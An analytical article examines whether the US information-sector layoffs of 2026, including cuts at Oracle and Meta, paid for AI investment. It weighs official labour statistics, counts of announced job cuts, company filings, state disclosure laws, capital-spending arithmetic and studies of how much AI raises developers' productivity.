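Payrolls can also shrink with few layoffs. Financial activities, the official group for banking, insurance and property, lost 103,000 jobs over the same year, nearly as many as the information sector. Yet its adjusted layoff rate in June was only 0.5%, compared with 2.0% in information. The financial sector is more than three times as large, so it lost a much smaller share of its jobs, and employers can make a small cut by not replacing people who leave. Information employers were replacing staff as well as reducing their number, and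 in June they hired at a higher rate than financial employers, 2.6% against 2.0%.

### Was the rest of the economy doing the same?

Layoffs across the economy barely changed in June, rising from 1.76 million to 1.79 million on the revised figures, and fell to 1.67 million in July. The information sector is such a small part of that total that even a large change in technology layoffs would have been hard to see.

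The information sector had the country's highest layoff rate in June before seasonal adjustment, but not after. Its adjusted rate was 2.0%, compared with 2.2% in professional and business services and 3.8% in arts, entertainment and recreation, where much of the work is seasonal or temporary. The information sector's rate was more unusual relative to its own past than relative to other industries.

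Employers in all industries announced 33,429 job cuts in July, the lowest monthly total in two years. From January to August they announced 529,914, down 41% from the same months of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

Most of that drop came from the government. Public employers announced 295,273 cuts in the first eight months of 2025, during the reduction of the federal workforce, and only 22,229 in the same months of 2026. Without government, the total fell by 15%. Without government or technology, it fell by 29%, from 494,850 to 352,559, while the technology total rose by 52%. The increase in technology was therefore not part of a general rise in announced layoffs. Cuts also rose in a few other industries, including transportation, where companies announced 42,279, nearly four times as many as a year earlier.

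Technology's share of announced cuts outside government rose from 17% to 31% between the two periods, partly because other industries announced fewer cuts. If technology companies had announced the same number of cuts as in 2025, their share would still have risen to about 22%.

By November the pattern had partly reversed. Employers announced 75,321 cuts, the highest total since May, but consumer-products companies led the list and technology accounted for only 9%. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and that BLS cut its earlier estimates for September and October by 78,000. The information sector, by contrast, had a tiny gain of 1,000 jobs.

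## What reasons did the companies give?

Companies gave several reasons for their job cuts around June 2026, and often named AI without saying whether it was replacing workers or whether they were cutting jobs to pay for it. Oracle, the best-known example, told investors that its use of AI had reduced its workforce, which is different from saying that the layoffs paid for AI. Employers across all industries cited AI for 31% of the cuts announced in June, but that figure doesn't separate these two explanations.

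A company may cut jobs to free money for AI investment, to replace workers with AI, to simplify its management, or to correct earlier over-hiring. Only the first matches the headline that layoffs funded automation. Suppose a company dismisses 100 of its 500 call-centre staff. If it does so because a chatbot now answers a fifth of the calls, AI has replaced them. If it does so to spend their wages on a data centre, the layoffs have funded AI investment, but the remaining 400 staff still have to answer every call.

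### Oracle named AI among several causes

Oracle had about 141,000 full-time employees on 31 May 2026, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. That was about 21,000 fewer than a year earlier, a fall of 13%, Cyprus Mail (2026) reported. Resignations and retirements add to the 21,000 and new hires reduce it, so it isn't the number of people Oracle dismissed.

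Oracle explained the cuts in the section of the filing that warns investors about risks. It said it was adjusting its workforce under an existing restructuring plan, in response to changes in management, products and strategy, as well as performance issues and acquisitions. It added that "the adoption and deployment of AI technologies across our operations have resulted" in further reductions. Oracle didn't say how many jobs it cut for each reason, so its statement about AI would be true whether AI accounted for 500 of the lost jobs or 15,000.

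Still, Oracle's wording is stronger than many corporate statements about AI because it describes something that has already happened. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that companies blaming AI for layoffs often mean only that they expect it to take over the work.

The filing is weaker evidence that layoffs paid for AI. Oracle warned that its restructurings might not deliver the expected "resource redeployment or cost savings benefits". It didn't say in that passage where the resources would go, though redeployment could well mean moving money from wages to data centres.

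News outlets drew different conclusions from the same filing. Cyprus Mail wrote that AI adoption had partly driven the restructuring. TechSpot's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, admits AI is reducing its workforce* gave AI a big role and added that a shortage of cash had contributed. The Next Web's *Oracle’s workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI* came closest to the claim that the layoffs funded automation, describing cash as "redirected" into data centres. That goes further than Oracle's own explanation of the cuts, though it may be a fair reading of the company's finances.

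Oracle's 21,000 also can't be part of the official layoff estimate for June, although Scott's article used it to illustrate that estimate. Oracle's financial year ended on 31 May, so the fall in staff happened before June. The Next Web reports that Oracle had been sending termination emails to staff in the United States, India, Canada and Mexico since the spring. Some of the Americans may have had a notice period that ended in June. But if they were still employees on 31 May, they would be among the 141,000, and their departures would not be included in the 21,000.

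Many of the 21,000 jobs Oracle cut were probably outside the United States, since only 49,000 of its remaining employees, or 35%, work there. If the cuts followed the same split, about 7,300 were American jobs, or roughly 600 a month over the year.

### What about Meta, Microsoft and the others?

Meta cut about 8,000 jobs and reassigned about 7,000 people to AI work. This fits the headline better than Oracle's statement does, but it doesn't show that Meta spent the saved wages on AI or that AI had taken over the work of those who left.

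In April, Microsoft announced a buyout programme that paid US employees who chose to leave. In July, it announced about 4,800 cuts, too late to explain departures in June, and said that AI was not replacing the people affected. That denial rules out only one of the explanations involving AI, because a company could still use the saved salaries to buy chips.

Other companies appear in press lists that give little information about their reasons. HR Dive (2026), a trade publication for personnel managers, reports that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, the social media company Snap and the payments company Block announced AI-driven layoffs in the first half of the year. TechSpot's longer list of companies making layoffs "as a direct or indirect result of AI" includes Cisco and the tax-software company Intuit. An indirect result could be many things, including cuts made to pay for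 AI, so we can't tell from the list why each company cut staff.

Of the cuts with a known size, only Meta's could have added much to the official figure for June. If all 8,000 people had worked in the US information sector and left that month, they would have made up 13% of the 63,000 layoffs and 40% of the increase over June 2025. The true shares would be lower if any of them worked abroad or left in another month.

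The estimate would exclude most of Cisco's cuts regardless of their date, because Cisco counts as a manufacturer. Block probably counts as a financial company. Cloudflare, Snap and Intuit are more likely to be in the information sector.

### How often did employers blame AI?

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts announced job cuts and records the reasons for them. Its *Challenger Report June 2026* (2026) attributes 14,029 of June's 45,849 cuts to AI, and 101,743 of the 443,604 announced in the first half of the year. The table combines the firm's monthly reports with the May figure from CME Group. The first row is the running total minus April's cuts.

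| Period in 2026 | Announced cuts, all industries | Cuts attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 217,362 | 27,645 | 13% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |

The number of cuts blamed on AI fell by 64% between May and June. Their share of all cuts fell much less because employers also announced fewer cuts for other reasons. By August, AI had dropped to fourth among the reasons given, behind restructuring, economic conditions and closures.

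It then returned in November. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) puts the total for the year to November at 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts, which leaves 26,218 for September to November. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, told reporters that consumer-products makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI.

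These swings are too large to reflect changes in what AI can do. The technology didn't get worse between May and August. A few big employers can change the monthly total substantially, and so can a shift in how companies explain their decisions.

The explanations have changed considerably since 2025. In the first half of that year, employers explicitly blamed AI for only 75 cuts, according to HR Dive, but blamed technology more broadly, including automation, for about 20,000. Andy Challenger suspected at the time that some of these were AI cuts that companies had described as a "technological update".

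The firm attributed 101,743 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026 and another 1,353 to automation, or about 103,000 in total. That total rose about fivefold in a year, far less than the jump from 75 to 101,743 in cuts attributed to AI alone.

### What counts as an AI job cut?

Challenger, Gray & Christmas draws on sources such as public statements and government filings, so the reasons it records for layoffs are mostly the ones employers chose to give. Its *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) describes two decisions that show how the firm sorts these reasons.

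Visa announced that it would cut 7% of its workforce as part of an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work. Challenger listed AI as the reason for all of those cuts. Because Visa was describing future changes, Challenger's AI total can include jobs that no AI system is doing yet.

Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, adopted new software and then eliminated 12 jobs for nurses who reviewed patients' use of care. The nurses' union said that AI was replacing them, which hospital leaders called misleading. Challenger couldn't determine which product the hospital was using, so it recorded the cuts as "Technological Update (possibly AI)". It uses this label when a company gives new technology as the main reason and only hints at AI.

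Challenger, Gray & Christmas appears to assign each job cut a single reason, because the numbers in its table of reasons add up exactly to the total. This is a problem for announcements like Oracle's. If a company cuts 1,000 jobs and AI accounts for 200 of them, the AI total could rise by 1,000 or by nothing, depending on which reason the firm considers the main one. In its April report, for example, the firm said that chemical companies gave AI as the main reason for their cuts in 2026, but that foreign competition was also causing them to cut back.

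The table puts jobs that AI replaced and jobs that companies cut to pay for AI in the same row. Andy Challenger has described both. In June he said technology companies were "automating roles, and reallocating budgets toward new capabilities". In April he had said that the money for the roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves.

His April comment is the clearest support for the headline from anyone who follows these announcements closely, but it is his summary of what companies were doing. The firm has not published how many cuts the comment applies to, so the number could be most of the 101,743 or a small part of them.

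Other reasons are just as hard to isolate. The firm attributed 54,661 cuts in the first half to restructuring and 34,218 to cost-cutting, and either category could include companies removing managers or freeing money for AI spending. It has no category for correcting past hiring, so cuts by a company that admitted to over-hiring would be counted under another.

Technology employers announced 139,156 cuts in the first half of 2026. Even if every cut that employers attributed to AI had been in technology, 37,413 of the sector's cuts, or 27%, would have had another main reason. The real share was higher, because companies in other industries, such as chemical makers, also cited AI.

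If June's 31% held for the official estimate of 63,000 layoffs, AI would have caused about 19,500 of them. But the 31% covers every industry, including food producers and hospitals, so AI's share of layoffs in the information sector could be much higher or lower.

### New York asked employers directly

New York was the only state already asking employers about automation when the June layoffs took place. Its version of the WARN Act, which requires advance notice of mass layoffs, applies to businesses with at least 50 employees. They must file a notice when they lay off at least 25 people or a third of the staff at one site, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*.

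Since March 2025, the layoff notice form has included a box for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Those who tick it must also name the technology. The National Law Review found that a little over a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had blamed AI or automation. Giella also reported in December 2026 that no notice had cited AI.

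This result probably covers the June layoffs. According to Entrepreneur, employers must file the form at least 90 days before a mass layoff, so notices for people leaving in June 2026 were due between early March and the start of April.

Zero ticked boxes is hard to reconcile with the national count of announcements. Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 20,432 announced cuts in New York in the first half of 2026. If employers there had blamed AI as often as employers did nationally, it would have accounted for about 4,700 of those cuts. Some layoffs would have been too small to require a notice, and AI-related cuts may be more common in states with more technology companies, but a few employers would still be expected to have ticked the box.

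Employers may have been less willing to name AI as a cause on a government form than in front of investors. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, points to a simpler problem, the lack of clear guidance. He says "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until employers are told what counts and whether they have to answer.

A company that dismissed staff to pay for a data centre could reasonably leave the box empty, because no technology had taken over their work. The New York results are therefore evidence against the claim that AI was openly replacing workers there, but they are much weaker evidence about whether layoffs were paying for AI.

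### New disclosure rules came too late for June

Two more states have since passed similar rules. Giella reports that Connecticut's took effect in October 2026 and requires layoff notices to address whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. California's governor signed a law in September that will require employers to tell workers when AI causes a mass layoff. The state will also have to publish a quarterly summary of jobs lost to technology.

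California's figures should be more useful than New York's because employers announced about four times as many cuts in California in the first half of 2026. The 83,161 cuts there made up nearly a fifth of the national total. But the law doesn't take effect until July 2027 and won't provide reasons for earlier layoffs.

New York's legislature also passed a broader bill in June. It would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI is affecting their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Supporters were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The annual reports could show when companies hire fewer people because of AI, which layoff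 notices miss.

The most direct federal proposal, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs linked to AI to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced it in November 2025 (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). A House version followed on 19 June 2026 (Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026).

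A second bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. It would also add questions about AI at work to federal surveys, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). At a Senate hearing on 29 July, Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, supported the bill but asked for standard definitions so that the answers would be comparable.

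Without such definitions, federal reports could repeat the problem with the Challenger figures. One company might report only the jobs AI had taken over, while another might also include everyone it dismissed to pay for AI. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

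Disclosure rules might even make companies say less. Andy Challenger expects them to word their announcements more carefully as regulation develops, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track.

On 3 December 2026, Giella still described the Clarity Act as a bill before Congress. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

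## Can job cuts pay for AI investment?

Job cuts can pay for only a small part of what the largest technology companies are spending on AI. If all 63,000 people laid off in June had worked for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta, the savings would cover about 2% to 3% of those companies' planned 2026 investment in data centres and other long-lived assets. The savings look more important next to reported profit or a shortage of cash. A smaller company that only buys AI software could cover the bill by cutting a few jobs.

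### Two meanings of "fund automation"

"Fund automation" can mean building data centres or buying AI tools for a company's own work. The word "automation" describes data centres poorly. Amazon rents computing power to other businesses, and Meta uses its data centres to run its apps and train AI models. Opening another data centre does not by itself reduce either company's need for recruiters.

If a company buys a customer-service chatbot with the wages it saves by dismissing support staff, the layoffs have funded automation in the ordinary sense.

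The huge sums in the news are mostly capital spending, meaning spending on assets that last for years. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon expects $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. That total includes satellites and also robots, which automate work directly, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said most of the money was for AI data centres.

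### How does a saved salary reach a data centre?

Suppose a company stops paying $1 million a year in wages and buys $1 million of servers instead. Wages are an operating cost, so the company subtracts them from profit in the year it pays them. It subtracts the cost of the servers gradually over their working life, which accountants call depreciation. If the servers last five years, depreciation is $200,000 a year. The company has spent the same amount of cash, but its first-year profit before tax is $800,000 higher.

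This gives a company worried about its profits a reason to cut staff while it builds. The advantage fades if the company keeps buying. After five years of spending $1 million a year on servers, it has five sets to depreciate at once, and the yearly charge reaches $1 million.

Spreading the cost doesn't help with cash, because the company pays for the servers when it buys them. Investors therefore also watch free cash flow, the cash a business generates from operations minus its capital spending. Free cash flow can be negative even when profits are high. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a record $112 billion profit in the second quarter of 2026, but Fortune (2026) found that 69% of it came from paper gains on stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic. Alphabet's free cash flow that quarter was negative.

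A company with negative free cash flow has to use its reserves, borrow or sell shares to cover the shortfall. Saving cash on wages reduces the shortfall dollar for dollar, but the cash saved is usually less than the full cost of the job. Lower costs raise taxable profit and therefore the tax bill, and Meta expected to pay tax at 15% to 17% for the rest of 2026. Technology companies also pay staff partly in shares, which count as a cost in the accounts but aren't paid in cash.

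### What could the layoffs save?

The official layoff figures don't include pay, so any estimate of the savings needs an assumption about what each job cost. The best starting point is an estimate by Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, that Meta's job cuts could save $3 billion a year. It comes from an Investor's Business Daily article in the comments on ComSoc's *Big Tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts!*, a post on a communications engineers' blog. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, so the estimate works out to about $375,000 a year per job.

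Meta also cancelled hiring for 6,000 open positions. If Mahaney's estimate included those, the saving would be about $214,000 per position. A range of $200,000 to $375,000 is therefore reasonable for Meta, but probably too high for the official sector, which also includes cinema staff and call-centre workers.

The four largest builders planned about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026. That is the sum of Amazon's $220 billion and the following:

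- **Alphabet:** up to $205 billion, according to Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026).
- **Microsoft:** about $170 billion, according to 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, a Chinese report on the company's results.
- **Meta:** up to $145 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

The table compares a year of savings with a year of capital spending. The assumed cost per job is lower for Oracle because about two-thirds of its remaining employees work outside the United States, where pay is usually lower.

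| Job cuts | Assumed cost per job | Yearly saving | Capital spending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,000 layoffs, low estimate | $200,000 | $12.6 billion | $740 billion | 1.7% |
| All 63,000 layoffs, high estimate | $375,000 | $23.6 billion | $740 billion | 3.2% |
| Meta, about 8,000 jobs | $375,000 | $3.0 billion | $145 billion | 2.1% |
| Oracle, 21,000 jobs, low estimate | $100,000 | $2.1 billion | $55.7 billion | 3.8% |
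| Oracle, 21,000 jobs, high estimate | $200,000 | $4.2 billion | $55.7 billion | 7.5% |

The first two rows exaggerate what the layoffs could have contributed, because most of the 63,000 people didn't work for those four companies. Counting only cuts at companies that are investing heavily in AI gives a similar result. PYMNTS's *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars* (2026) reports that the Financial Times found nearly 50,000 cuts at Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft by late July. At $200,000 to $375,000 each, these cuts would save $10 billion to $19 billion a year. The same companies and Alphabet were on course to spend well over $800 billion on AI in 2026, so the savings would cover about 2% at most.

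Those 50,000 jobs were around 6% of the corporate staff at Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft, which implies a total of roughly 800,000. Dismissing all 800,000 would save about $300 billion a year at the higher figure, only about half of the roughly $590 billion the companies were putting into capital spending.

### Layoffs cost money first

Layoffs free up little cash in the first few months. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported $1.18 billion of severance costs for the 8,000 people it laid off in May, or about $147,500 each. At a saving of $3 billion a year, Meta needs nearly five months to recover the severance.

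Those months hadn't started for most of the 8,000 by the end of June. Meta still counted them in its headcount on 30 June and expected most to be gone by the end of September. Few, if any, can therefore be among the 63,000 layoffs in the official June estimate.

If the laid-off employees left at the end of August on average, Meta would save about $1 billion in wages in 2026, slightly less than it would spend on severance. The cuts would add nothing to that year's AI budget and would only begin to help in 2027.

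Oracle's restructuring costs, including severance, rose to $1.8 billion in the year to May 2026 from $374 million the year before, according to TechSpot. Oracle would need about five to ten months of savings to recover that money, on the assumptions in the table. This estimate is rough because the 21,000 is a net fall in staff and the $1.8 billion isn't all severance.

### Tests that favour the claim

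Comparing wages with capital spending understates how much layoffs help a company's reported profit. Capital spending reduces profit through depreciation, which is much smaller than the spending itself while a company is expanding. Meta recorded $12.4 billion of depreciation and amortisation (a similar charge for assets such as patents) in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the full-year charge would be about $25 billion, and a $3 billion saving would offset 12% of it.

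The saving looks even larger compared with the increase in depreciation. Meta's depreciation charge was $4.1 billion higher than in the first half of 2025, or about $8.2 billion higher at a yearly rate. The layoffs could offset more than a third of that increase.

In July, Meta told investors that it still expected operating profit, which is profit before interest and tax, to be higher in 2026 than in 2025. Because its depreciation is growing by billions of dollars, it needs more revenue or lower costs elsewhere to meet that forecast. Wages are one of the few large costs it can cut within a year.

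Applying the same test to all 63,000 layoffs requires assuming how long the assets last. If the $740 billion of equipment and buildings lasted five years on average, depreciation would be $148 billion a year, and the savings from the layoffs would cover 9% to 16% of it. Buildings last much longer, but the industry is now buying mainly equipment that wears out quickly. About three-quarters of Microsoft's capital spending in the quarter to September went on short-lived assets, mostly processors.

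Depreciation will also catch up with spending. Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet bought $51.4 billion of property and equipment in the third quarter but charged only $8.4 billion of depreciation. Much of the difference will reduce its profits in later years, when savings from today's layoffs will offset a smaller share of depreciation.

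Savings on wages also recur every year, whereas the company buys each chip once. Meta's savings of $3 billion a year would add up to $15 billion over five years, or about 10% of its 2026 capital spending. But Meta will need to keep building and replacing equipment during those years. If it spent $145 billion in each of them, the savings would again cover 2% of the $725 billion total.

Spending is more likely to rise than to stay level. Gerut quotes Melissa Otto of S&P Global, who put technology companies' capital spending at $404 billion in 2025 and expected $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Even at the higher estimate, savings from the 63,000 layoffs would cover only 6% of the increase from 2025 to 2026.

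A company can invest more upfront by borrowing against the money it saves. With $3 billion a year, it could repay a five-year loan of about $13 billion at 5% interest, enough to cover 9% of Meta's 2026 spending. If it paid only the interest, it could borrow $60 billion, or about 40% of that spending. But it would still owe all $60 billion when the chips wore out, and would have to borrow again to replace them.

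### Where did the money come from?

Most of the money for AI building in 2026 came from the companies' existing businesses, and most of the rest came from investors and lenders. The table shows how far cash from operations covered capital spending. Amazon's capital spending and Meta's third-quarter operating cash were calculated from the other two figures in their rows.

| Company and period in 2026 | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
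|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 12 months to September | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |
| Alphabet, July to September | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta, April to June | $31.9 billion | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Meta, July to September | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Cash from operations covered 80% of Amazon's capital spending over the year and 82% of Alphabet's in its latest quarter. Amazon (2026) reported that its free cash flow had turned negative, from $14.8 billion in the previous 12 months, and attributed the fall mainly to higher purchases of property and equipment.

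Alphabet had negative free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, and the third quarter was worse. Its free cash flow over the 12 months to September was still positive, at $19.7 billion.

Microsoft was an exception. It still had positive free cash flow in the quarter to September, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a report on its results by the Chinese news agency 财联社. Its capital spending of $45.2 billion that quarter included finance leases, which let a company use equipment or buildings now and pay for them over several years.

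Ending share buybacks freed far more cash than layoffs could. Meta spent $22.9 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. The difference is more than seven times what the layoffs would save in a year. Alphabet also bought back no shares in the first nine months of 2026.

Both companies raised new money as well. Meta borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter, bringing its long-term debt to $83.7 billion. It also plans to sell a new class of non-voting shares, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

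In the third quarter, Alphabet raised $28.7 billion in debt and $12.4 billion from selling shares, together more than four times the quarter's shortfall. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company had already raised $84.8 billion from selling shares in June. That is more than three times the most that all 63,000 layoffs that month could save in a year.

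Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have borrowed about $500 billion since 2024 to build AI infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). At 5%, the interest alone would cost them $25 billion a year, slightly more than the highest estimate of savings from the 63,000 layoffs.

Lenders have since become more cautious. By July, the extra interest they demanded on bonds from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had risen, according to *AI Investment Boom Faces Rising Credit Risks* (ANI, 2026), which reports on research by the investment bank Jefferies. Worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to the industry newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

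Tighter lending could make layoffs a more important source of money from late 2026, because a company that can't borrow has more reason to cut its wage bill. But tighter lending can't explain the layoffs in June, when AI companies were still borrowing nearly five times as much as in September.

Companies have also promised to keep spending for years. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Alphabet's third-quarter filing listed $1.08 trillion of commitments, some stretching past 2031. A company with commitments that large needs money from customers and lenders to meet them, however many people it dismisses.

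### Companies with less cash

Layoffs can fund a larger share of a company's capital spending when its payroll is large relative to that spending. Oracle's capital spending was about $395,000 for each employee remaining in May, while Meta's plan for 2026 came to about $1.9 million per employee. Cutting the same proportion of staff would therefore pay for a larger share of Oracle's capital spending than of Meta's, even though Oracle's average employee probably costs less.

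Oracle also has less cash to spare. The Investor's Business Daily article reported that analysts expected its free cash flow to be negative for the next three financial years. Saving $2 billion to $4 billion a year wouldn't pay for Oracle's data centres, but it would reduce how much the company has to borrow from increasingly cautious lenders.

Even at Meta, the saving is large compared with the shortfall. A full quarter of savings would be $750 million, more than a third of the $2.1 billion the company was short in the third quarter. In the spring, analysts expected Meta's free cash flow to fall from $44 billion in 2025 to $2.3 billion in 2026, so the company might well have decided that another $3 billion a year was worth having.

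### The bill for AI tools

For companies that buy AI tools instead of building data centres, layoffs can easily cover the cost. Suppose a software company with 1,000 employees spends $1,000 a month per employee on AI tools, or $12 million a year. If an average employee costs $200,000 a year, the company can pay for the tools by cutting 60 jobs, or 6% of its staff. If the tools cost $100 a month per employee, it would need to cut only six jobs.

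About half of US businesses were paying for AI subscriptions in March 2026, up from 23.5% at the start of 2025, according to estimates by Ramp, a corporate card company. Amazon reported that Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, had grown nearly sevenfold in a year. Some of that spending is for AI in products the companies sell, and neither figure measures a typical company's AI bill.

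Some layoffs are too large for the cost of AI tools to be the only reason. The payments company Block planned to cut roughly 4,000 jobs, or 40% of its staff. At $200,000 per job, that would save about $800 million a year. To use up that money, Block would have to spend about $133,000 a year on AI tools for each of its roughly 6,000 remaining employees, so it probably expected much of the saving to go towards profit or other spending.

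Companies' spending on AI tools also helps pay for data centres. Amazon's cloud sales rose 39% in the third quarter, and Google Cloud's more than doubled. If customers cut jobs to afford their AI bills, part of what they saved went to Amazon and Google. This indirect funding could exceed what the companies building data centres saved through their own layoffs, but company accounts don't show which customers cut jobs to pay for AI.

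### What Meta said about the trade-off

The clearest statement that job cuts offset AI spending came from Meta. In April, its chief people officer, Janelle Gale, told employees that the layoffs would help Meta "to offset the other investments we're making". She didn't name the investments in that sentence, but soon afterwards Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, described people and computing infrastructure as Meta's two main costs. He told employees that spending more on one left "less capital to basically allocate to the other".

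Mahaney also expected Meta to reinvest the savings. In January, Meta had forecast total expenses of $162 billion to $169 billion for 2026, and some analysts noted that it didn't lower this range when it announced the layoffs. Severance cancelled out most or all of the wage savings in 2026, so the layoffs gave Meta no reason to change the forecast. The unchanged forecast therefore doesn't show that Meta had already found another use for the money.

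The statements by Gale and Zuckerberg are good evidence that AI spending added to the pressure to cut jobs, but weaker evidence that it caused the cuts, because Meta might have wanted a smaller workforce anyway. Enrico Moretti, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that technology executives would rather talk about AI and efficiency than admit that they hired too many people. Money saved by correcting that mistake could still go towards chips, but the chips wouldn't be the reason for the layoffs.

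The best argument against Zuckerberg's claim is that Meta could have kept the 8,000 employees and bought the same chips. On 30 June, according to its accounts, the company had $90.3 billion in cash and securities it could readily sell, about 30 times what the layoffs would save in a year. Keeping the employees would have lowered profits and required a little more borrowing, so Meta was choosing how much of the cost shareholders should bear.

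## Is AI doing the work of the people laid off?

AI does a growing share of the work in software development, but no study shows that it took over the work of the people laid off in June 2026. The best evidence that AI affects employment is about hiring. Employers have hired fewer young workers in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, and layoff figures don't count people who were never hired. There is less evidence about layoffs, and the most direct comes from California.

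### Tasks, jobs and layoffs

AI can take over some of the tasks in a job without replacing the whole job. For example, a team of ten programmers might spend half their time writing code and the other half deciding what to build, checking each other's work and fixing faults. If AI writes all the code, it does the equivalent of five people's work. The company could then lay off five people, keep all ten and build twice as much, or let the team shrink as people resign. Only the first choice adds to the layoff figures.

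A test of an AI system can show that it performs a task. To show that AI removes jobs, a study has to find companies producing as much as before with fewer people. Linking AI to a particular layoff requires further evidence that AI took over the dismissed worker's tasks and that the employer didn't hire a replacement or move the job abroad.

### A company that doubled its developers' output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and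 44.3 in April 2026.

Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 46% gain. The gain was about 12% when a developer first used the tools and grew with use.

The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter statistical methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, and neither was significant at the 95% level. These methods understate a gain that builds up over time, according to He and colleagues.

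Random assignment avoids the problem of self-selection. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company that randomly chose which of 4,867 developers got an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Access to the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. Current tools do far more than suggest the next line, so the trials are better evidence that AI raises developers' output than of how much it does so in 2026.

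At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, even as the company produced more code. This is a crude measure of quality because it misses faults that nobody has traced yet, and people were checking less of the code. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. Each human reviewer still had to handle twice as many pull requests as before.

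The study doesn't report layoffs, but its figures imply that more people at the company were writing code as output per developer doubled. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold and pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, so the number of people submitting code must have grown by about 50%. Some of the additional people may have been managers, who had the largest percentage gain in output.

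He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry because the company placed no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. AI use raised output by 44% in code projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that was not statistically significant. Companies that depend on decades-old code may therefore find it harder to replace programmers than young companies would.

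### More code, but not much more software

A company needs finished products, and AI has increased those much less than it has increased code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

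The researchers estimated the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. Together, these raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions that users can install) by 30%.

The choice of measure makes a large difference to how many people a company appears to need. The last column divides 100 developers by the gain in output:

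| Measure of output | Gain with AI | Developers needed to match the old output of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 180% | 36 |
| Projects | 50% | 67 |
| Releases | 30% | 77 |

An executive who looked only at the volume of code might conclude that 64 out of 100 developers were unnecessary, while one who looked at releases might conclude that 23 were. Both figures are based on the assumption that the company wants no more software than before, but cheaper programming could lead it to build more.

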